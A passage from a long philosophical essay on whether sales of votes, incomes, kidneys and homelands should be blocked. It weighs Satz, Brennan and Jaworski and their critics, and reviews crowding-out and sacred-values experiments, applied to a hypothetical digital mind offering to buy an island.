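Selling a vote still scores high for harm to equal standing even when the seller is wealthy and well advised, because the seller no longer has an equal share in making the laws. Selling a guaranteed income still does some damage to equal standing, because rich people who have sold theirs no longer depend on the scheme and may vote to cut it. Satz cites a similar worry from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, that a captain who was sure of a place in a lifeboat might steer a riskier course.

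In the homeland case, weak agency remains a concern because children and later generations lose the island without having any say. This may not justify a ban, since parents who emigrate also decide for their children, though they usually leave behind a country to which the children can return. Whether the offer undermines equal standing depends on the terms of resettlement. The offer includes permission to settle elsewhere, but this does not guarantee citizenship, so even a multimillionaire may have no vote in her new country.

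If the new country makes the islanders full citizens, very little in Satz's account counts against a sale by well-informed adults. The table does not include the loss of the place itself. Satz accepts that people may object to markets that pass all her tests, such as a market in something their religion forbids them to sell. Someone who thinks no sum could replace the island must rely on Madock's or Anderson's arguments.

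### Regulation or a ban

Satz says that the law should not necessarily forbid a noxious market, since a ban may leave poor sellers with something worse. Many of the problems that give a market high scores have other remedies. Better information can strengthen agency, and redistribution can reduce vulnerability. When she scores different ways of supplying kidneys, an open market does badly on all four parameters. A scheme that pays people for organs to be taken only after they die does well on all four, provided that nobody has a reason to hasten a death.

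Regulators could redesign the sale of a guaranteed income too. They could require the buyer to put $500,000 of the price into a fund that neither the seller nor her creditors could touch. At a return of 4% above inflation, the fund would pay her $20,000 a year indefinitely, and she would have $9.5 million left to spend. She would have given up her claim on the state but kept a minimum income. Someone who thinks a guaranteed income should never be for sale needs another reason to reject this arrangement, because Satz's worry about destitution applies only if the fund could fail.

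Her later work is more favourable to bans. In *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, Satz (2023) largely sets aside weak agency and unequal power and asks how markets affect democratic institutions even when traders are well informed and equally placed. Her earlier book accepted private schools alongside public ones, but she now thinks her argument "suggests the banning of private schools", because contact between children of different races and classes reduces prejudice, and no parent can create a mixed school alone.

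By similar reasoning, a democracy might forbid even rich people to sell their guaranteed incomes, so that everyone kept a stake in the same scheme. This argument would answer the proposal for a protected fund, but it needs evidence that sellers stop supporting the scheme. Satz still often prefers redesigning markets to banning sales. For labour markets, she suggests stronger unions and seats for workers on company boards.

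### Equals in which society?

The citizens in Marshall's account share a government, but the buyer of an island may live under a different one. The toxic waste memo already raises this difficulty. Satz can easily say the trade might harm people and exploit poor countries, but she finds it hard to connect the trade directly with a loss of equal status. She asks instead whether a country that sends its waste abroad shows equal concern for the people who live there, which is a much vaguer test than whether citizens have equal votes.

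Her other parameters do apply across borders. Satz agrees with Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson that Summers cheated by treating each country as one person. A country can gain from importing waste while the people beside the dump lose badly. Similarly, $100 billion paid to an island's government might leave many islanders with nothing. We can object to that without deciding whether the islanders and the buyer are fellow citizens.

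Equal standing also has a less demanding form, in which people recognise each other as sources of legitimate claims and can press those claims without asking permission. This form could hold between strangers in different countries, and perhaps between humans and digital minds. But it would not obviously forbid a sale between them that both sides understood and could refuse.

If digital minds became citizens of the same society, Satz's ideal of equal citizenship would protect them too. They would need whatever allows them to take part as equals, which would probably be something other than schools and hospitals. The ideal might then give humans a reason to share political power or public money with the newcomers, as well as a reason to keep what they have.

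Under Satz's vulnerability parameter, the buyer could even be the vulnerable party. She counts a market as suspect when one side needs the good far more than the other, and a super-beneficiary might need an island's cheap power far more than rich islanders need to stay. The islanders would then be in a position to exploit the buyer. The danger to them would come from the buyer's other advantages, such as thinking thousands of times faster than any lawyer they could hire, and a ban on selling the island would not remove those advantages.

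The objection that selling votes destroys equal standing among humans applies whoever the buyer is. If one neighbour sells her vote and another keeps his, they are no longer political equals, even if the buyer is a digital mind on another continent that neither will ever deal with again.

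## Objections to blocking exchanges

Walzer, Sandel, Anderson and Satz would each block some sales that people want to make. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski think payment cannot turn a permissible act into a wrong one. If they are right, anyone who may give a house to a digital mind may also sell it to one, and a law that forbids only the sale is a mistake.

### If you may do it for free

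*If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* (Brennan and Jaworski 2016), a chapter of *Markets without Limits*, argues that if people may have, use and give away a thing, they may also buy and sell it, except in special circumstances. Brennan and Jaworski also accept a Principle of Wrongful Possession, which holds that if it is inherently wrong to have or do something, it is normally wrong to buy or sell it too. Paying for a murder is wrong, for example, because murder is wrong even when nobody is paid for it.

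They also accept incidental limits, which come from some other duty. Kevin should not sell his camera if he has promised Jane that he won't, and a shop should not sell or give a baseball bat to a man who announces that he will beat his girlfriend to death with it. They deny that there are inherent limits, which would make it wrong to sell certain kinds of things that people may own and give away. They therefore defend the sale of kidneys, sex, places in a queue and even votes.

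Their remarks on voluntary slavery show that the thesis is conditional. They do not know whether a person may choose to become someone's slave for life. They say that if doing so for $1 million is wrong, doing so for nothing is also wrong, and the money is not what makes it wrong. They could not tell the father in Block's example whether to accept the rich man's offer.

They offer no general proof but try to rebut their critics one at a time. In *What the Commodification Debate Is and Is Not About*, another chapter of the book, they imagine someone writing *The Moral Limits of Hats*, which argues that it is wrong to lie while wearing a hat. The claim is true, but the hat isn't what makes the lying wrong. They expect that clarifying the question this way will eliminate perhaps half the cases critics complain about.

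Some counterexamples are harder to dismiss. Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of “Meaning”*, discusses the philosopher Mark Wells's example of charging for something one has a duty to do. A passer-by may rescue a drowning child for free but may not demand $1,000 first. Brennan and Jaworski could call the duty to rescue incidental. But every judge's job includes a duty to rule for a plaintiff who has the law on her side, and no judge may take the plaintiff's money for doing so. If Brennan and Jaworski count even that duty as incidental, their critics lose little by conceding that all limits are incidental.

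The drowning child example could also count against human sellers. If people had a duty to share land with digital minds that needed it far more, an islander who held out for $10 million would resemble the passer-by at the pond, and she could properly give the land away but not sell it.

Taylor (2016), in *What Limits Should Markets be Without?*, complained that Brennan and Jaworski's book contains three distinct theses, two of them open to counterexamples. In *If You Can Do It For Free …*, a reply to a review by Geoffrey Hodgson, Brennan and Jaworski have since stated the more cautious thesis that for anything people may give away, some realistic way of structuring a market would make selling it permissible. This version can accommodate the pond case, since a town may pay lifeguards a salary. But it implies only that some way of selling an island home is acceptable, and the $10 million offer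 may not be that way.

### Why not sell the homestead?

Suppose an islander, Ana, has no children and owns a homestead with a house, a few fields and a stream. A digital mind has managed her accounts and kept her company for ten years, and it wants to use the stream for cooling water. If Ana left the mind the homestead in her will, few people would say she had wronged anyone. Instead, she sells it to the mind for $10 million and moves to the mainland.

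It is hard to say what the money has made worse. Ana may be just as grateful to the buyer and just as sad to leave. Some critics say that housing markets estrange people from their homes. *Cash Rules Everything Around Me* replies that if such estrangement is objectionable even when a society distributes its goods fairly, then so is every form of large-scale cooperation.

Money does change how many people do the same thing. Perhaps one islander in a decade would give a homestead to a digital mind, but a standing offer of $10 million might persuade 9,000 of the 10,000 islanders to leave within a year. The rest could lose their school and ferry. Brennan and Jaworski could correctly reply that 9,000 gifts would do just as much damage, but nobody expects 9,000 gifts. They write that "incentives incentivize" and accept that a market in murder might make a bad thing worse. Payment can also make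 individually harmless acts so common that together they do harm.

Regulation gives them a good answer. They say their thesis is compatible with strict controls on every market, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Markets without Limits*, they think it reasonable to regulate a market to protect third parties. The island could therefore permit 50 sales a year. But in giving this answer, they concede much of what a critic may have wanted. Agmon points out that the thesis, even if correct, defeats only arguments against commodification, not those against alienation or marketization. An islander who supports the quota objects to an open market in homesteads, but need not think that Ana did anything wrong.

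### What payment means

Brennan and Jaworski aim much of their argument at what they call semiotic objections, which this section calls symbolic. Someone who makes a symbolic objection claims that a sale expresses the wrong attitude, such as contempt for the human body, and is therefore wrong even if it doesn't harm or exploit anyone.

Critics of blocking exchanges reply that the meaning of payment is a convention. Sparks summarises their evidence in *Can't Buy Me Love* (2017). People buy and sell pets and still love them, and collectors trade paintings they revere. In some cultures, people regularly exchange money for sex with no sign that they regard it as a mere commodity. If payment can accompany such different attitudes, it does not inherently express any one of them.

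A convention about what a sale symbolizes can do harm. Suppose a culture regards selling a kidney as an insult to the body, and patients die because few people donate. Brennan and Jaworski would keep the market and change the convention. In *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, the article on which this part of their book is based, they argue that a market's usefulness can be a reason to condemn the symbolism instead of the sale.

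This argument gets stronger as the price rises. A ban would cost the islander in the earlier example the whole $8 million she stood to gain, which is a large loss to impose for the sake of a convention, especially one she may not share. Islanders who do share it would refuse the money anyway, so they lose nothing by keeping it.

But a conventional meaning can still do harm. The meaning of a racial slur is conventional too, and people don't accept that as an excuse for using one. Brennan and Jaworski could answer that people give up very little by avoiding slurs, whereas some patients die if kidneys can't be sold. Conventions are also slow to change, and Panitch (2025), in *The Double Bind Revisited*, suggests that attitudes may change only after the law does. She adds that some practices do more than send a message. Segregated lunch counters insulted Black Americans, but they were also unjust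 in themselves, and changing what they symbolized would not have removed that injustice.

### Preferences and evidence

Sparks argues that a buyer always expresses a preference, and that no convention can change this. His example is a politician who buys a majority when she could have tried to win people's approval. Bought votes and freely given votes both help put her in office, but only freely given votes show approval, and by buying votes she shows how little she cares about having it. A vote also cannot be both sold and freely given, so each vote she buys is one she can no longer win through approval.

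Sparks tells a similar story about Brennan and Jaworski, who sold acknowledgements in their book. He would rather have earned one by being helpful. But a reader who buys an acknowledgement can still earn another, so Sparks thinks the objection is weaker here than for votes.

In *Come On, Come On, Love Me for the Money*, Brennan and Jaworski reply that people can buy things such as votes without having defective preferences, and that Sparks has not shown that acting on a defective preference is wrong. A politician who buys votes might value approval but fear losing. Sparks grants that an individual buyer may have a good excuse, but argues that a society that permits a market in votes still shows too little regard for political approval.

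His argument does not apply to Ana's homestead. A vote given freely differs from a bought one because the voter's reasons are part of its value, but the stream cools hardware equally well whether the land is given or bought. If the digital mind also wanted the islanders to welcome it as a neighbour, it could not buy that welcome, but it could still buy the land without pretending that the purchase included it.

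Jonker doubts that symbolic objections are needed. He borrows a distinction between two kinds of meaning from the philosopher Paul Grice. In Jonker's terms, smoke on the horizon indicates fire when fire causes it, and expresses a call to war when people have agreed to use it as that signal.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who objects to a sale because of what it means. If the sale expresses contempt only by convention, people can change the convention, as Brennan and Jaworski recommend. If it indicates real contempt, the objection is to the contempt itself and no longer to what the sale symbolizes. Jonker thinks Sparks faces this dilemma too. If buying votes is evidence of a bad preference, the problem is the preference and whatever encourages it.

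Rondel rejects this conclusion. He argues that markets have some symbolic limits, which come from the meanings of particular goods, a view closer to Walzer's. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, agrees with Brennan and Jaworski that market symbols are contingent and matter less than the benefits of markets, but argues that the best expressive objections were always about wrong normative attitudes. His position is closer to Jonker's than to Rondel's.

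Jonker advises critics of markets to say plainly what a sale does or reveals. Satz has called prostitution a "theatre of inequality", and Jonker replies that the actual inequality is what matters. Likewise, instead of complaining that buyouts express contempt for her people, an islander could say that the buyer ignored their assembly, if that happened. Jonker also warns that critics who treat trade as a kind of speech make it easier for companies to claim free-speech protection for it.

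### Does anyone hold the view under attack?

In a 2015 Bleeding Heart Libertarians post on *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, an article he co-wrote, Brennan called symbolic objections the most common class of objection to markets. James Stacey Taylor thinks this is badly mistaken. In *Markets with Limits* (2022), he argues that almost nobody believes people may give certain goods away but never sell them, and that probably nobody objects to a trade solely because of what it communicates. He had earlier defended Satz, in *Satz and Semiotics* (2020), against the charge that she makes a symbolic objection.

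He seems right about Satz, who explicitly avoids resting her case on what goods mean. His general claims are harder to accept. Radin named a category of things that people may give but not sell, and the law in most countries treats kidneys that way. Sandel also comes close to a purely symbolic objection. Jonker reports Sandel's view that auctioning orphans would express the wrong way of valuing children even if it harmed nobody. But Sandel, like almost everyone, has other reasons to oppose such an auction, and those would support a ban without the symbolic one.

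So Brennan and Jaworski may have refuted an argument that few of the bans they oppose depend on. Brennan partly acknowledged this in a 2016 lecture. According to Duke University's *Markets Without Limits* (2016), he set aside misallocation, harm to others and harm to the traders as legitimate worries, then concentrated on symbolism. For votes and islands, the worries he set aside matter most.

### When a ban leaves the seller poorer

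A critic of bans can also grant that a sale is bad for the seller but argue that stopping it is worse. In *Contested Commodities* (1996), Radin called this problem the double bind, a phrase she took from the feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye. Letting a poor woman sell sex or carry a child for money may degrade her and reinforce the low status of women generally, but if the law stops her, she loses the income or earns it illegally and in more danger.

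Panitch argues that a ban can create the exploitation people expect it to prevent. Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 lets surrogates recover their expenses but forbids anyone to pay them for carrying a child. It also forbids brokers to arrange paid surrogacy. She writes that agencies operate anyway and cite the Act when they refuse to pay surrogates. They can offer foreign clients a lower price because surrogates earn no wage and the state covers their medical care.

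She finds a similar pattern in India, where surrogates do receive money. In research by the sociologist Amrita Pande, a counsellor at a clinic in Gujarat said she got clients the best possible deal while teaching surrogates not to be greedy or treat the arrangement as a business. Surrogates were expected to treat their service as a gift even though the clients were buying it.

Panitch defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone whose consent is defective. Critics often say that paying for a pregnancy or a kidney meets this definition, because poverty forces the seller to accept. She replies that an offer of money gives the seller another option, whereas a gunman takes options away. An unpaid surrogate, however, bears all the burdens while others profit, and an agency deceives her if it describes a business as an exchange of gifts.

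This is a strong objection to laws that ban payment to the giver but leave everyone else free to make money. It does not show that unpaid giving is generally exploitative, since a woman who gives her sister a kidney may know exactly what she is doing, and there may be no one profiting from it. It also does not settle whether Canada should pay surrogates or shut down the agencies, since either would end the deception.

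If an island let people donate their homesteads to digital minds but not sell them, agents for the minds might go from house to house asking for gifts, and the lawyers, surveyors and removal firms would all charge fees. A generous family could give up a home worth $2 million and receive only its travel costs. If the island allows the transfer at all, payment would at least give the family money to start again.

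Radin concluded from the double bind that a society should consider redistributing wealth and power so that people no longer face the dilemma. In the meantime, she thought, it should decide separately about each thing people want to sell and keep reviewing its decisions. Panitch largely agrees. She thinks markets in sex and surrogacy would have no place in a just society because they undermine women's self-respect. In today's society, she would rather give women better alternatives, including a basic income, than make payment a crime. She admits there is little evidence yet on how a basic income would affect these markets.

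Redistribution might not remove the desire to accept a $10 million offer. Suppose an islander wants to sell his home to pay for his daughter's surgery. Free health care would remove that pressure, but he might still want the money, since even on a comfortable $50,000 a year he would need 200 years to earn as much. Once he is no longer desperate, a sale is less likely to harm him, but a ban would still deny him the $10 million. The double bind is therefore a reason to relieve poverty before anyone makes such offers, but a defender of the ban needs a different reason to forbid them afterwards.

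### Whose good is the ban for?

People often complain that such bans are paternalistic, meaning they overrule competent adults for their own good. This objection differs from the double bind, which concerns whether a ban leaves the seller better or worse off. Most of the Indian kidney sellers in the study Satz cites regretted the sale, so a ban might have left them better off, and the double bind would then be a weak objection. But the ban would still have overruled them, along with others who had no regrets.

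Brennan and Jaworski also object to paternalistic bans. If selling a guaranteed income for $10 million would be reckless, giving it up for nothing would be even more reckless, so a paternalist should ban the gift first. The paternalist can answer that hardly anyone is tempted to give the income away. This is a sensible reason to regulate sales more closely, but a paternalist who answers this way accepts that the danger is in giving up the income and that money only makes people more likely to do it.

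A ban that protects people other than the seller is not paternalistic, even if it restricts the seller in the same way a paternalistic ban would. For example, a ban on kidney sales also protects borrowers from lenders who would treat a kidney as security. Someone who defends the ban for this reason can accept that every seller knows her own interests perfectly. Likewise, a citizen who sells her vote for $10 million may be making an excellent bargain, but the law can still stop her to protect the people the buyer would govern.

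But anyone who makes this argument is asking sellers to bear a cost for other people's benefit, and should be able to justify its size. If 9,000 islanders want to sell and each would gain $8 million, a ban that protects the 1,000 who want to stay costs the sellers $72 billion, or $72 million per person protected. Panitch similarly objects that bans meant to preserve altruism mostly restrict what women may do with their bodies.

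A fund to keep the school and the ferry running may be a much cheaper way to protect the people who stay. If running them costs $20 million a year, a $500 million fund earning 4% above inflation would pay for them indefinitely. The buyer could provide this fund for about half of one per cent of the $90 billion it is already spending on homes. The fund could not bring back friends who had left, but people do not normally have a right to stop their friends from moving away.

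Critics can also present a symbolic objection as a worry about third parties. *Commodification and the Freedom to Enjoy a Common Social Meaning* (2015), an excerpt from Brennan and Jaworski's book published on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, discusses Anderson's defence of limits on markets in the name of freedom. Brennan and Jaworski call the idea that a sale reduces other people's freedom to enjoy a good's shared meaning one of the stranger arguments they have met. The idea has some merit, since people cannot keep up a custom alone. But a villager who stops going to church also weakens a custom that his neighbours value, and they may not force him to attend. If the remaining islanders lose only the feeling that homes there are beyond price, and not a service such as the ferry, they have no better claim against Ana than the neighbours have against the villager.

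### Which blocks survive

A ban on sales is safest from Brennan and Jaworski when people may not give the good away either. Their argument then has nothing to work on, because its condition is false. Where gifts are permissible, a ban needs support from the effects of selling, and without such effects only symbolism remains:

| Exchange | May people do it for free? | What could justify a ban on sales |
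|---|---|---|
| **Transferring a vote** | No | The rule against transferring votes at all |
| **Giving up a guaranteed income for good** | Probably not | Society's duty to keep everyone above a minimum |
| **Making an enforceable promise to hand over a baby** | No | The mother's right to change her mind |
| **Giving up a kidney** | Yes | Pressure on people who want to keep theirs |
| **Transferring most of an island's homesteads** | Doubtful | Losses to those who stay and to later generations |
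| **Transferring one homestead** | Yes | Symbolism alone |
| **Thanking someone in a book** | Yes | Symbolism alone |

The ban on buying votes is the blocked exchange that most clearly withstands these objections. *Markets with Just a Few Limits* (Cato Unbound, 2015) rejects Brennan and Jaworski's defence of vote-buying, even though it supports their thesis.

The guaranteed income is a less obvious case, because an heiress may decline hers. But she can leave each payment unclaimed and still ask for the next one if she loses her fortune. Following John Rawls, Panitch argues that citizens can sell neither their equal rights nor their entitlement to a social minimum, because they need both to take part in society as equals. On this view, the state should refuse to cancel the entitlement permanently, even if the heiress asks for nothing in return. A protected fund like the one described in the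 previous section might also satisfy this duty, so the argument supports a guaranteed minimum more firmly than any particular way of paying it.

Panitch thinks consent to what happens to one's body must be ongoing, so no court should make a surrogate undergo a caesarean because she once agreed to it. The same holds if she agreed out of kindness rather than for money. Panitch's argument about the body therefore rules out enforcing such promises, but it doesn't rule out paying women who keep them.

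A law that let Ana give away her homestead but not sell it would be the hardest to defend. Its supporters could still argue that each sale leads her neighbours to think of their own homes as assets, which weakens their attachment to them in a way that a gift would not. This argument is about how money affects people, so it does not depend on symbolism. Brennan and Jaworski reply that critics usually lack evidence for such claims, and that the best studies suggest markets improve people's character.

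## Experiments on offering money for valued things

Critics of selling often predict that payment will change how people regard what they sell. A blood donor who receives $20 may stop thinking of the blood as a gift. The corruption argument could hold without this prediction, since a sale could degrade a good even if nobody's attitude changed, but people who make the argument often rely on it.

Economists call one version of the prediction "crowding out". A payment crowds out a motive if it weakens a reason, such as public spirit, that people already had for doing something. If it weakens that reason enough, offering money can lead fewer people to do the thing. Motives are hard to observe, so researchers mostly measure what people do, or say they would do, and then argue about why.

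### A nuclear waste site in Switzerland

The best-known example is *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), in which the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository near their homes, first without compensation and then with it. According to *Crowding-out* (2013), an article about the study, acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. The size of the payment made no difference, although some offers reached $8,700 per person.

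*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that the same people answered both questions. At least 80 of the 305 must therefore have accepted the site without payment and then refused it when offered money. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that these residents had seen the repository as a civic duty until the offer turned it into a business deal.

If the residents had been bargaining, larger offers should have won some of them back. But they may have taken the offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. They may also have wanted to make a point when they were asked a second time, with money added. And because this was a survey, their answers weren't binding.

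The Swiss result does not imply that fewer islanders would leave if someone paid them. Half of the Swiss residents were willing to take the waste without payment, so they had a public-spirited motive that money could weaken. Few islanders would leave without payment, so there is little willingness for money to crowd out.

### Fines for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied what people actually did. They observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for arriving more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. Averages calculated from the published counts show what happened:

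| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini give two explanations for their results and say they cannot tell from their data which is right, though people often cite this study as proof that money drives out morality. In the explanation based on social norms, parents had regarded the teacher's patience as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. They went on treating it as a service after the fine ended, under a norm that Gneezy and Rustichini call "once a commodity, always a commodity".

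Their other explanation works even if every parent is selfish. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the manager would impose nothing worse than a 10-shekel penalty, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. On this account, their view of the teacher's time need not have changed.

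In a follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded each family's lateness at ten centres over 18 weeks and found the same pattern. Lateness increased most among families who had often been late before the fine. This is slightly at odds with the idea that the fine mostly relieved considerate parents of guilt, since these families had already shown the least restraint.

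*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, an online replication by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, had a different result. It described the day-care situation to people recruited through Amazon's MTurk and asked how they would behave. They expected to be late less when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not change. But people may be poor at predicting how they would react to a fine, so the replication weakens the original explanation more than the original finding.

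Small payments may be a special case, so these experiments provide little evidence about how people would respond to $10 million. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would deter lateness. In another of their experiments, people answering questions from an IQ test did worse when they earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer than when nobody mentioned payment for answers. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) reports that students collecting for charity also raised less for low pay than for no pay, and raised most for a non-monetary reward.

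### Paying for blood

The debate about crowding out began with blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, which relied mostly on paid donors. He argued that paid blood was less safe, because sellers had a reason to hide illnesses, and that buying it was wasteful. He also thought it reduced people's opportunities to give to strangers. According to *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013), he did not predict that payment would reduce the supply, although this is commonly believed.

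Niza and her colleagues found seven randomised studies that compared people who were offered a reward for giving blood with people who were not. The studies had 93,328 participants, and the rewards were worth between $3 and $15. Pooling five of the studies, they estimated that a reward multiplied the odds of donating by 1.22, with a margin of error from 0.91 to 1.63, so rewards may have had no effect. They concluded that rewards were a waste of money. They also found no sign that rewards reduced donations.

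A review in *Science* the same year, by the economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim, was much more favourable to payment. It covered field studies of actual donors in the United States, Argentina, Switzerland and Italy. According to IZA's *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences*, 18 of the 19 rewards increased donations without making the blood less safe. The exception was a free cholesterol test.

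The size of the reward may explain part of the disagreement. In a large experiment in Argentina, reported in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found that only the more valuable rewards brought in extra donors. Niza and her colleagues' estimate also rose, from 1.22 to 1.85, when they replaced one study's $5 offers with its $15 offers, though it became much less precise.

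Payment does not always make people less willing to give afterwards. Italian law gives some employees a paid day off when they donate blood. Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, found that donors who lost their eligibility for the day off continued to donate more often than before. However, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim report in *Rewarding Altruism?* that people in an American experiment who received a surprise reward were later less likely to donate than people who received none.

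Paid and unpaid giving can also exist side by side. Paid donors in the United States supply 75% of the world's plasma, the liquid part of blood, according to AABB (2025), an association of blood banks. *Is Paid Plasma Crowding Out Voluntary Blood Donations?* finds no significant evidence that paid collection reduces unpaid blood donation. Each 1,000 extra plasma donations was associated with 80 to 100 more blood donations, though this is a correlation and the relationship varied between cities.

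The evidence for crowding out looks strongest when people only imagine being paid. Donors in one Italian town said they would stop giving blood if they were paid €10 in cash, but not if they received a voucher worth the same. Macis argues in *When field studies diverge from lab experiments* that early evidence of harm came largely from surveys and artificial scenarios like this, and that studies of real donations contradict it. People may like to think that money would insult them as donors, but still accept a gift card when they are offered one.

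Researchers have not settled whether offering money generally crowds out people's other motives. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* says early studies often found crowding out, but later work finds that incentives often succeed. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, describe the evidence on paying landowners to protect nature as mixed. The effects of money may also be smaller than either side expects. Irsova's meta-analysis of studies of pay and performance finds that the effect in field experiments is zero or tiny after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

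Giving blood is a poor model for giving up a homeland. A donor's body replaces the blood, and the donor can refuse next time. *A fair exchange*, an article in favour of compensating kidney donors, warns against applying evidence from regular, low-stakes blood donation to a single high-stakes gift of a kidney. Leaving an island for good is even less like giving blood than donating a kidney is.

### Taboo trade-offs

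Merely naming a price makes some people angry. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value "sacred" if a moral community treats it as infinitely important and refuses to compare it with ordinary goods. Exchanging something sacred for money is a taboo trade-off. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another's.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 127 members of campus political groups about nine taboo sales. These included sales of votes, American citizenship, body parts and a substitute's military service, and resembled those on Walzer's list. On an outrage scale from 1 to 7, the taboo sales averaged 4.48, compared with 2.68 for ordinary purchases such as food and legal services. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were all outraged, but the libertarians, of whom there were only 12,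 hardly minded.

Tetlock and his colleagues suggest that people are outraged when someone applies market rules to a relationship that has other rules, and they cite Walzer's spheres of justice. Their results support Walzer's account as a description of how most people think. But the libertarians understood what a vote was as well as anyone else and did not agree that its meaning ruled out selling it.

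In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. Participants were angriest when he chose the equipment and salaries after deliberating for a long time. When he saved Johnny, their average outrage was 3.4 if he had deliberated for a long time and 1.5 if he had decided quickly. When he had to choose between two dying boys, however, they thought better of him for deciding slowly.

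This is awkward for a considerate buyer who asks the islanders' assembly for permission. The assembly will probably look loyal if it refuses at once, but if it commissions a report on the $10 million, holds hearings and then refuses, it may face lasting anger for having considered the offer.

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) also found that people often accept a taboo trade-off when it is presented as routine or tragic. A buyer could describe the island as a refuge for a million digital minds with no other place to live, so that the islanders seemed to be choosing between two homelands. This would give the islanders a real reason to reconsider if it were true, but if it were only public relations, their change of mind would not be evidence about whether they should sell.

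### Offers of money for land and peace

The most relevant experiments on homelands took place among Israelis and Palestinians. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. The researchers described possible peace deals and measured respondents' anger and support for violent opposition.

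All the participants opposed the compromises, but some ruled them out no matter how much their people would benefit. Ginges and his colleagues call this group moral absolutists. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a deal. In one experiment, the settlers' versions were:

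- Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, and the result is two states.
- Israel does the same, and the United States pays it $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- Israel does the same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

Adding money or another practical benefit made the non-absolutists less hostile to the deals, as an economist would expect, but made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The same pattern appeared among settlers, students and refugees, and with benefits as different as cash for each family and a life free of the threat of war.

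A symbolic concession had the opposite effect on the absolutists. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by about three-quarters. Among students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust at the deal. The concessions did not make people more confident that the other side would carry out the agreement, so greater trust does not seem to explain the change. The absolutists apparently wanted their opponents to give up something sacred too, or to acknowledge what the absolutists were losing.

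The deals were hypothetical, however, and the sums were modest for each person. The American payment totals $100 billion, the same as the offer for the island, but split among about seven million Israelis it comes to only about $140 a year each. Outside the laboratory, the Sioux have refused a large court award for the Black Hills, so real money does not always overcome this kind of objection.

Other studies report similar results, though many involve the same researchers. In a 2010 study described by E-International Relations, Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred objected more violently to giving it up when the deal included substantial aid or relaxed sanctions. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review from Atran's group, concludes that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could well backfire, but accepts that devotion may coexist with much practical calculation.

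### What a refusal can mean

An islander who turns down $10 million may think the sale is wrong, distrust the buyer or hope for $20 million. Raising the price and paying in advance would help to tell these reasons apart, as they would with critics of buyouts. The experiments also suggest that she probably has a moral objection if better terms make her angrier and an apology or an acknowledgement of her people's title calms her.

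At most, the experiments show that people hold the objection, and a sincere moral objection can be mistaken. People have felt outrage at interracial marriage and at charging interest on loans. A change in motive is also not wrong in itself. If the Haifa parents came to see late care as a service and had paid the teachers properly for it, nobody would have had much to complain about. The fines went to the owners, and the teachers who stayed late received nothing extra, so their complaint would be about unpaid work, whatever the parents thought they were buying.

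Evidence that payment works does not show that selling is acceptable. The objection to selling votes would stand even if every seller remained as public-spirited as before. Crowding out matters much more for a single homestead like Ana's, because the case for banning its sale depends on the claim that each sale changes how the neighbours see their own homes. The blood donation studies make that claim harder to assume, although none of them measured attachment to a place.

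A generous offer could divide the islanders. If they resembled the settlers, about 5,400 of the 10,000 might become less opposed to selling as the price rose, while the other 4,600 became more opposed. Those who wanted to sell would then have to live among neighbours who were angrier than before the offer. Average opposition across the island might barely change, so a buyer who looked only at the average would miss the division.

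A symbolic concession might reduce the anger, but it is not obvious what a digital buyer could concede. The Israelis and Palestinians each had something sacred to give up, whereas a digital mind may have no homeland. It could acknowledge that the island belongs to the islanders, apologise for any pressure it had put on them, and permanently renounce the right to buy their graves and meeting places. Such gestures might persuade some absolutists to negotiate, but in the experiments symbolic concessions only made people less hostile to a deal, which does not mean they would consent to one.

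## Subsistence

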